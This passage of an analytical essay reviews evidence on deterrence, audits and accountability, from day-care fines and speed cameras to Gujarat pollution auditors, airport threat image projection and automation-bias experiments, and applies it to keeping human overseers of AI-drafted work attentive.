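These objections don't apply to the patrol trial or the studies of California and Florida, which don't rely on such comparisons. But those studies don't show that severity is irrelevant. Nagin describes a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", which Nagin takes as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) complain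 that researchers usually study certainty alone, although every punishment also has some severity and some delay. They think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime.

### A small fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied a fine for parents who collected their children late from day care. Detection was nearly certain, since parents knew the staff would notice, and the penalty was very low. The researchers observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

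Late pick-ups at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of about 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. After the centres dropped the fine in week 17, the average was about 19. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. Before it, a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents now knew that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. A related explanation is that parents had felt a duty to be on time, but once there was a fine they felt that they were buying a service.

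The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data because nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he said he was not allowed to talk to the teachers, according to remarks reproduced by Econlib in 2005. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded with a new trial in ten centres, reported in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. This time they recorded each family separately and got the managers to agree to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after the fine was removed. The write-up is a short draft that seems never to have been published in a journal, as a reader pointed out in a discussion quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024). Survey respondents who imagined being the parents said they would be late less often with a fine, but people may not predict their own lateness well.

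A French town had the opposite experience with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced a charge. Officials had first consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All 32 centres changed at once, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

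Employers who plant errors in an overseer's queue could repeat the mistake of the Haifa day-care centers, where more parents came late after a small fine for late pickup was introduced. If employers deduct a token amount for each missed error, overseers learn that skipping a draft costs a few dollars at most, when before they may have feared for their jobs. If the penalty grows with repeated misses and can end in dismissal, overseers could lose much more.

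### Fines for drivers

Traffic offences resemble careless checking in some ways. Drivers pass the same junction repeatedly, they often speed or miss a light without deciding to, and the usual penalty is a fine.

Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records of more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70%. According to the Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, those who had paid 35 euros became as likely to keep to the limit as those who had paid 70. In another paper, Dušek and Traxler found no robust difference in later speeding between drivers who got their tickets quickly and those who waited longer. Apparently the drivers learned from the ticket that the cameras worked and that a fine followed, and the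 size of the fine and the speed of the ticket mattered much less.

Severity appears to matter more in studies of red-light running. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that violations in the United States and Israel fell sharply after increases in either the fine or the chance of detection. *The Response to Large and Small Penalties* reports that cameras in two US cities, by raising the chance of detection, reduced violations by about half. It also reports an elasticity of violations with respect to the fine of about −0.20, so a 10% higher fine leads to about 2% fewer violations. At that elasticity, doubling the fine would prevent about 13% of violations.

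The cameras look far more effective, but they probably raised the odds of a ticket by much more than a factor of two. If a camera makes a ticket thirty times as likely, cutting violations by half corresponds to the same elasticity of −0.20. Raising certainty may work better in practice partly because certainty usually starts low enough to leave plenty of room for increases. An employer who now rechecks one draft in 1,000 can recheck thirty times as many, but multiplying a $1,000 penalty by thirty would make it $30,000, which many overseers could not pay.

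### Swift and certain punishment on probation

In 2004 Hawaii began a probation programme, later known as HOPE, that applied the certainty principle. Under ordinary probation, officials often responded to violations late and inconsistently, then imposed a long jail term after one final violation. HOPE used frequent random drug tests and punished a failed test or missed appointment with a few days in jail, after which the person returned to probation. Lattimore and MacKenzie (2016), in *Does Swift, Certain, and Fair 'Work'*, describe the early evaluations as promising but not conclusive. Even so, similar programmes had started in 28 states by 2015.

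Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives these results:

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |
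| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

The differences in visits and payments were statistically significant, but the researchers found no difference in arrests, revocations or the share of people with a new conviction. People on HOPE averaged more new convictions, 0.50 against 0.3, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes. HOPE also cost more, according to the trial's final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018). Poor delivery is unlikely to explain these results, since the sites generally followed the model closely.

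The programme improved behaviour that probation officers could easily see and punish, such as turning up for appointments, but crime stayed about the same. An employer could get the same result with AI oversight. If software penalizes referees for signing a ruling without opening the case file, they will probably start opening it, but they may not read it. A planted error tests reading more directly, because referees can't catch it just by opening the file.

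### From offenders to overseers

Penalties may be less effective at preventing missed errors than theft, because theft is deliberate and an overseer may miss an error while trying to find it. The traffic studies are somewhat encouraging, since tickets reduced speeding even though much speeding is thoughtless. But drivers can check the speedometer and slow down, while overseers have no similar display to show them that their attention has slipped.

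Most of the evidence for certainty also concerns visible policing. Nagin recounts that robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, while fraud changed less. Rubber-stamping resembles fraud because it happens at a desk, out of sight of police patrols. Nagin also finds only limited evidence that catching offenders after the event deters others, which is when an audit of signed drafts would catch them. Delayed detection can still work on the people it catches, since drivers slow down after receiving speed-camera tickets by post. An employer who audits overseers should therefore tell them about every lapse the audit finds, even if there is no fine.

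Overseers will also discover how often anyone checks. Police crackdowns usually lose some of their effect while they are still going on. Nagin, citing work by Sherman, attributes this to offenders learning by trial and error that they had overestimated the risk. Mears and Stafford likewise stress that people learn from the times they avoid punishment. An overseer may have a hundred such experiences in a week or two. In the Nevada example, where each unread draft carries a 1-in-200 chance of a sanction, 61% of referees who sign 100 drafts unread will have suffered no sanction. If the chance were 1 in 20, fewer than 1% would escape sanction.

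Very harsh penalties can make punishment less certain. Nagin's 1998 review cites research finding that tougher sentences for drunk driving commonly failed, apparently because judges and juries refused to convict people they thought the law would punish too severely. A manager who would have to dismiss a good referee over one missed citation is similarly tempted to overlook the mistake, and the other referees will notice if the manager does.

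## Field trials that audit the checkers

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did work much like an AI overseer's, examining what someone else produced and signing a report on whether it was acceptable. But the factories they audited chose and paid them, so they had a financial reason to overlook violations, unlike a manager who overlooks a good referee's missed citation out of reluctance to punish.

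### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to commission an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The formal penalties for cheating are severe. The regulator can withdraw an auditor's certificate and void the same auditor's reports on other plants. But regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

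The researchers ran a two-year trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
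- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

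At the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules. The plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% fell in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. Many auditors had probably measured nothing, since plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000.

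Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened or ordered closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases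 where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the average effect is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contribute a lot to it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

More frequent inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate part of the project in which retired officials raised the number of government inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction.

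### Which of the changes worked

The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a back-checked auditor would still win customers by being lenient. The researchers also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

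Some evidence suggests that the second-year bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, but when the bonus began, it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen so suddenly, so auditors had probably become more honest. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so the bonus's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes made at the same time. The researchers showed auditors how the pay formula scored their first-year readings, which may have been the first feedback on accuracy that many of them had received. The number of audit firms in the scheme also rose from 18 to 27.

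The bonus was also too small to cover the cost of honest work by itself. The researchers estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making them up. The highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. Auditors who did the work presumably also feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. They reported more pollution under the new rules from the start, even though nobody had specified any sanction in the first year.

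Back-checks may have had a separate effect. Auditors working under the old rules had no reason to expect back-checks until the colleges began their unannounced visits. Auditors whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

For AI oversight, the flat fee may matter as much as the back-checks. An auditor can't pay for 40,000 rupees' worth of measurements out of a 24,000-rupee fee. Similarly, an employer who adds back-checks without giving overseers enough time to review would be testing only part of the Gujarat reform.

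### Village roads in Java

In Java, the government audited the people who built village roads. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road under a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money.

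The central government normally audited about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, officials told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The survey team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with each village's accounts. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

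In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about 8. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction more than anything the auditors corrected. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those not yet audited.

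Almost a fifth of the money still went missing, even though everyone knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts. Such findings could embarrass officials but seldom proved theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare, so an audit did not necessarily lead to a sanction. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. In those villages, the estimated share of missing spending fell to about 6%.

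Officials may also have replaced theft with favouritism towards relatives, which the auditors didn't look for when they inspected the accounts and the road. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. About 30% of households had such work. Olken found no similar increase among villagers with many social connections, who should also be easier to trust. This suggests that relatives weren't hired just for being more reliable. Similarly, if an employer audits only approvals, an overseer can avoid trouble by rejecting every difficult draft.

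Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Handing out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had no significant effect on total missing spending. It did reduce the theft of wages, perhaps because workers came to defend their own pay. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later built on the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that these efforts had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. Formal audits may therefore weaken informal monitoring. In an office, colleagues who used to point out each other's careless reviews might stop if they thought that was now the auditor's job.

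### Fictional weapons at airports

Airports have long used planted errors, the method that Yin and colleagues propose for AI review. Airport screeners look at X-ray images of luggage and decide whether each bag might contain a weapon or a bomb. Real bombs almost never appear, so a screener could pass every bag for years without being caught. A technology called threat image projection adds fictional bombs to the X-ray images.

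Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how threat image projection works at a European airport. The system stores about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. It randomly selects about 3 in 100 bags and superimposes one of these images on the bag's X-ray. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, a colleague searches the bag by hand or tests it for explosives. The system also tells screeners when they have missed a fictional threat.

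Threat image projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at airports. It records each screener's hits and misses and calculates their hit rate, the percentage of fictional threats they detect. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must undergo extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

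Screeners with higher hit rates on fictional threats also tended to find more real ones. Buser and colleagues compared these hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which for an average screener means finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%.

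It is harder to say whether projection makes screeners better at their job. Average hit rates at the airport rose over four years to around 90%, but Buser and colleagues point out that screeners may have become more skilled or may have come to recognise the images. They had no comparison group of screeners who worked without projection, so their data show that projection measures detection fairly well, but not that it improves detection.

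Some of the fictional threats look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

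These artefacts inflate the scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images in a simulated task, and the researchers estimated that removing the artefacts would lower the average hit rate by about 1 percentage point. Leaving out the images with little clutter, which are easier to search, lowered it by about 10 points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the scores overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Similarly, an employer who plants errors in short, simple drafts will overestimate how well overseers review long ones.

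### How many tests a fair score needs

A screener's score also depends on luck. Someone who detects 80% of threats in the long run could easily score from 72% to 88% on a set of 100 images, and from about 60% to almost 100% on a set of 20.

Buser and colleagues used 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners to work out how many images a screener must see to be scored fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups or for a first impression. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. When average hit rates were below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Over the whole four years, it took an average of 214 images to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. By the last six months, most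 screeners scored so well that it was hard to tell them apart, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw in that period.

Overseers of AI would take a long time to accumulate that many tests. If one in twenty of a Nevada referee's drafts contained a planted error, the referee would have to review 4,280 drafts to complete 214 tests. At ten to thirty minutes a draft, that would take four months to a year of full-time work. The exact number would differ for referees because it depends on how much they vary in ability. But an employer who dismissed a referee based on the first ten planted errors would be acting largely on chance.

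A small payment for each planted error caught, or a small penalty for each one missed, avoids this difficulty. Overseers have a reason to read because they know the average consequence of reading or not reading, even if ten results provide little evidence about any one overseer. A larger number of results matters for decisions such as retraining, promotion or dismissal.

### Why people miss rare targets

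Screeners can miss threats even when they are trying to find them. In experiments published from 2005 onwards, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe's group later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that confirmed it in professional screeners.

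Psychologists distinguish between how well someone can tell a threat from a harmless object and how much evidence that person needs before raising the alarm. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the prevalence effect to a change in how much evidence people need. Suppose a dark shape appears in 60% of bags with a bomb and 5% of bags without one. If half of all bags contained a bomb, a bag with that shape would be 92% likely to contain one. If only one bag in 1,000 did, the likelihood would be about 1%, and a careful screener who let the bag through would be right about 99 times out of 100. Similarly, a referee who has read hundreds of good drafts may notice an odd citation and reasonably assume it is correct.

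Better AI therefore weakens overseers' incentive to read and makes those who do read every word less willing to treat something odd as an error.

Buser notes that this willingness depends partly on the consequences of each kind of mistake, so rewards and penalties should be able to change it. But someone readier to raise the alarm will also raise more false alarms. In the example, a screener who stopped every bag with the dark shape would stop about 83 harmless bags for each bomb. A penalty for missed errors alone could likewise lead overseers to reject many good drafts. An employer who wants to prevent that also has to count wrongful rejections, which a hit rate like the airport's leaves out.

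More frequent targets ought to help, which is one reason airports use projection. If the system adds a fictional bomb to 3 bags in 100, the dark shape now signals a threat, real or fictional, about 27% of the time, so pressing the button becomes worthwhile. But the immediate feedback can undo part of the benefit. Once the system shows that the threat isn't fictional, the chance of a real bomb is back to about 1%. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through projection may then wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, which keep screeners expecting threats that the system didn't create. None of these airport studies tested payoffs or feedback separately, so how much either one reduces the effect in daily work is still unknown.

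Screeners seem to lose less attention during a shift than the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study, who refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Buser reports a laboratory experiment in which screeners remained equally able to detect threats for a full hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners' hit rate fell over a session only when they had to examine many images per minute. Screeners may have held up better than the testers because they are trained for this work and threats appeared regularly in their images. The field result suggests that lower quotas could prevent some misses that penalties would not.

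### Comparing the checks

The three systems differ in how often someone checked, what the people under scrutiny learned and how they could get around the check.

| | Gujarat auditors | Javanese road builders | Airport screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check | 20% of readings | 100% of villages | About 3% of bags |
| Feedback | Accuracy score after a year | Findings read out in public | Immediate, after each test |
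| Who checked | Engineering colleges | National audit agency | Software |
| Way around the check | Cleaner operation on the day of a visit | Jobs for relatives | Spotting images that look fake |

A higher chance of being checked didn't guarantee a bigger effect. In Gujarat, colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings, and false reports fell by about 80%. In Java, auditors went to every village, and missing spending fell by about 30%. The Gujarat scheme also changed who chose and paid the auditors, so the drop there can't all be credited to the back-checks. But the back-checks produced much better evidence than the Java audits. A college that repeated a measurement within days could show that the auditor's number was wrong, whereas a missing receipt in Java might mean theft or bad filing. An employer could get similar evidence by having a second referee review the same draft.

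The people who do the checking also need to have nothing to gain from a good result. The colleges in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they had no customers to lose by exposing a false report. Duflo and colleagues caution that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude if the scheme ran longer than two years. Software can't take a bribe, but an airport or employer that wants good figures can choose easy test images for it to use.

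About 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit report in a given year, under both the old and new rules, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. The plants that did submit one knew when the auditor would visit and could run their pollution controls that day. Projection has a narrower gap, in that it tests how well screeners read X-ray images but not how well they search a bag by hand. This is another reason airports still send people through the checkpoint with real weapons.

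## Laboratory experiments on accountability, stakes and AI advice

The Gujarat reform simultaneously changed the auditors' fees, their independence and how often someone checked them, and the airport studies had no comparison group. In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same task and automated advice, and tell only one group that they will have to justify their work, or that they will be penalized for mistakes. Psychologists began running such experiments in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. Recent ones use chatbots and image classifiers.

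### Simulated cockpits

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a typical task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

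The aid raised the share of correct responses from 84% to 89%. But students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it overlooked, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen each time. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the instruments tended to make more errors of both kinds.

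That pattern suggests that people might make fewer errors if they had to answer for them. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of ignoring the instruments and believing that the aid had better judgement.

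Ordering people to check achieved less. In another experiment in the NASA report, with 144 students, Skitka found no detectable benefit from telling them that they must verify every instruction, showing the word "Verify" beside each one, or adding a second crew member. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but made as many omission errors as the others. Adding a "please verify" line to an employer's AI tool would probably do little.

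Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, however, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had done better.

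This second result is only a correlation, because the researchers could control which pilots had to justify themselves but not which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Pilots who have just flown well may also be more willing to claim responsibility for the flight. Finally, researchers who look for patterns after seeing the data will find some by chance.

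Imposed accountability may have had no effect on airline pilots because they already answer to an employer and a licensing authority, and their own lives depend on the instruments. An interview with a psychologist would add little to that. If so, extra accountability should help most where overseers answer to nobody, and least in professions that already discipline their members.

### Being responsible and having to explain

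Researchers have made people accountable in several ways, and the weaker ones seem to have less effect. In an experiment on personnel selection, some participants read that they were responsible for the hiring decision, while others read that the AI could make errors. The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' data more closely, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants.

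Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, draws a distinction that may explain why the reminder failed. Responsibility is an obligation, while accountability means being ready to explain one's actions to someone. The participants in the hiring experiment learned that the decision was theirs, but that does not by itself mean anyone will ask about it. Nevada referees are in much the same position. The state's employment department says that they answer for every ruling, but this describes only responsibility unless someone asks them how they reached a ruling.

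In most earlier experiments, the researcher was in the room and acted as an authority figure. To test whether accountability works without one, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the game. With eleven outcomes and 40 people, one or two differences could easily arise by chance. The comparison group also had an unusual reason not to try, since they thought the game didn't count.

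The task in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is closer to an overseer's job. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, except when they were accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on the worse aid, or they may have relied less on both aids and done more of the searching themselves. The result is also weak evidence that accountability removed the difference, because there were only about 13 students in each combination of aid and accountability.

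### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

Accountability can also make people worse at judging evidence. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability produces more careful and self-critical thought only when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. They found that the audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask about their reasoning, and more concerned with how they reached the decision than with a particular outcome.

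The timing matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. A referee who learns before opening a file that a colleague may ask about it has a reason to look for weaknesses in the draft, but one who is first asked after signing has a reason to look for arguments that the draft was fine.

People who know what their audience wants can simply provide it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. They suggest that managers who must report a decision may consider how much the recipients will value an algorithm's advice. A referee whose department has just bought an expensive tool might likewise find it safer to agree with the tool, even when a supervisor is paying attention. A later section covers experiments that test this kind of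 pressure more directly by letting an evaluator see how much someone uses AI.

Wilkins objects that people outside the laboratory usually know their audience. An employer could partly address this by drawing reviewers at random from several offices, so that an overseer can't predict who will review their decisions. Management would also help by not revealing how often it wants overseers to agree with the AI.

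Psychologists distinguish *outcome accountability*, having to answer for a result, from *process accountability*, having to answer for how one reached it. If a referee signs AI drafts unread and most of them are good, a supervisor who asks only about results will seldom question the referee. Asking which documents supported a ruling can reveal that the referee didn't read the draft, whether or not the AI was right. Process accountability therefore avoids the weakness of penalties for bad outcomes, which are imposed less often as the AI improves.

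But people can fake a process more easily than a result. Probationers under Hawaii's HOPE model turned up for more appointments without committing fewer crimes, and a referee can learn to write a plausible note about a file after a quick search. A well-informed questioner would probably catch such faking more often than someone using a checklist, but would cost more.

### Ten cents an answer

None of the experiments so far used money, and most used aids from before the chatbot era. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Some participants could get advice from a language model, and the rest could not. They were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers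 chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

The first two experiments involved no money. In Study 1a, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b used prepared wrong answers. The gap was larger there, with people without AI declining 44% and people with it declining 3%.

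In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. Participants were told about these stakes once at the start of Study 2, and were reminded of them before every question in Study 3. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the earlier experiments people had to request it.

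| Experiment | Money at stake | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | No | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | No | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

Having money at stake improved accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments. It closed about a third of the accuracy gap between them and people who had the same stakes but no AI. In Study 2, people with money at stake also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. In Study 3, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53. Asking less can't fully explain the improvement, because in Study 4 the advice appeared on screen without anyone having to ask, so people with money at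 stake must have rejected more of the wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking the advice and how much from participants trusting their own memory.

The stakes did much less to make people admit ignorance. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer. They found no such interaction, but people with AI rarely declined, whatever the stakes. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake got 17% of questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, losing an average of about 38 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 8 cents on average, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

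Participants' confidence helps to explain this. With equal gains and losses, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. If those ratings are taken as probabilities, most answers looked like good bets to the people with AI. Someone who is 73.5% sure should decline only if a wrong answer costs more than about 28 cents. A penalty makes people avoid risks they notice, but the AI's answer had kept participants from noticing the risk of being wrong.

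Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had answered correctly. The researchers also tried the questions on stronger models, which often got all but the hardest one right, so people used to better models had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments show that people defer to a bad AI they have no reason to suspect. An overseer is in the same position when a previously reliable tool has just developed a fault.

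### Telling right advice from wrong

Because the AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong, anyone who trusted it less did better. Most AI systems in use are wrong less often, so rejecting more of their advice can do more harm than good. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts are wrong, and a new penalty frightens referees into rejecting 20 more drafts at random. On average, they will stop two more bad rulings and throw out 18 good ones. To be useful, a penalty has to make overseers better at telling right advice from wrong.

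*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people on reasoning puzzles that tempt them towards a quick but wrong answer, using a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In Study 3, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback.

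Among participants who consulted the chatbot, money and feedback raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. They also raised the share who followed right advice from 88% to 92%. A fall in trust alone would have moved both kinds of advice in the same direction, so people had become better at telling them apart. (Participants chose when to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have consulted it on somewhat different questions.)

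Even so, people with money and feedback followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. They got 64% of the puzzles right without the chatbot, but only 46% when it was available and wrong. For people without money or feedback, the figures were 42% and 31%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the motivated group and about 12 in the unmotivated group, so it led many motivated people away from answers they could have found on their own.

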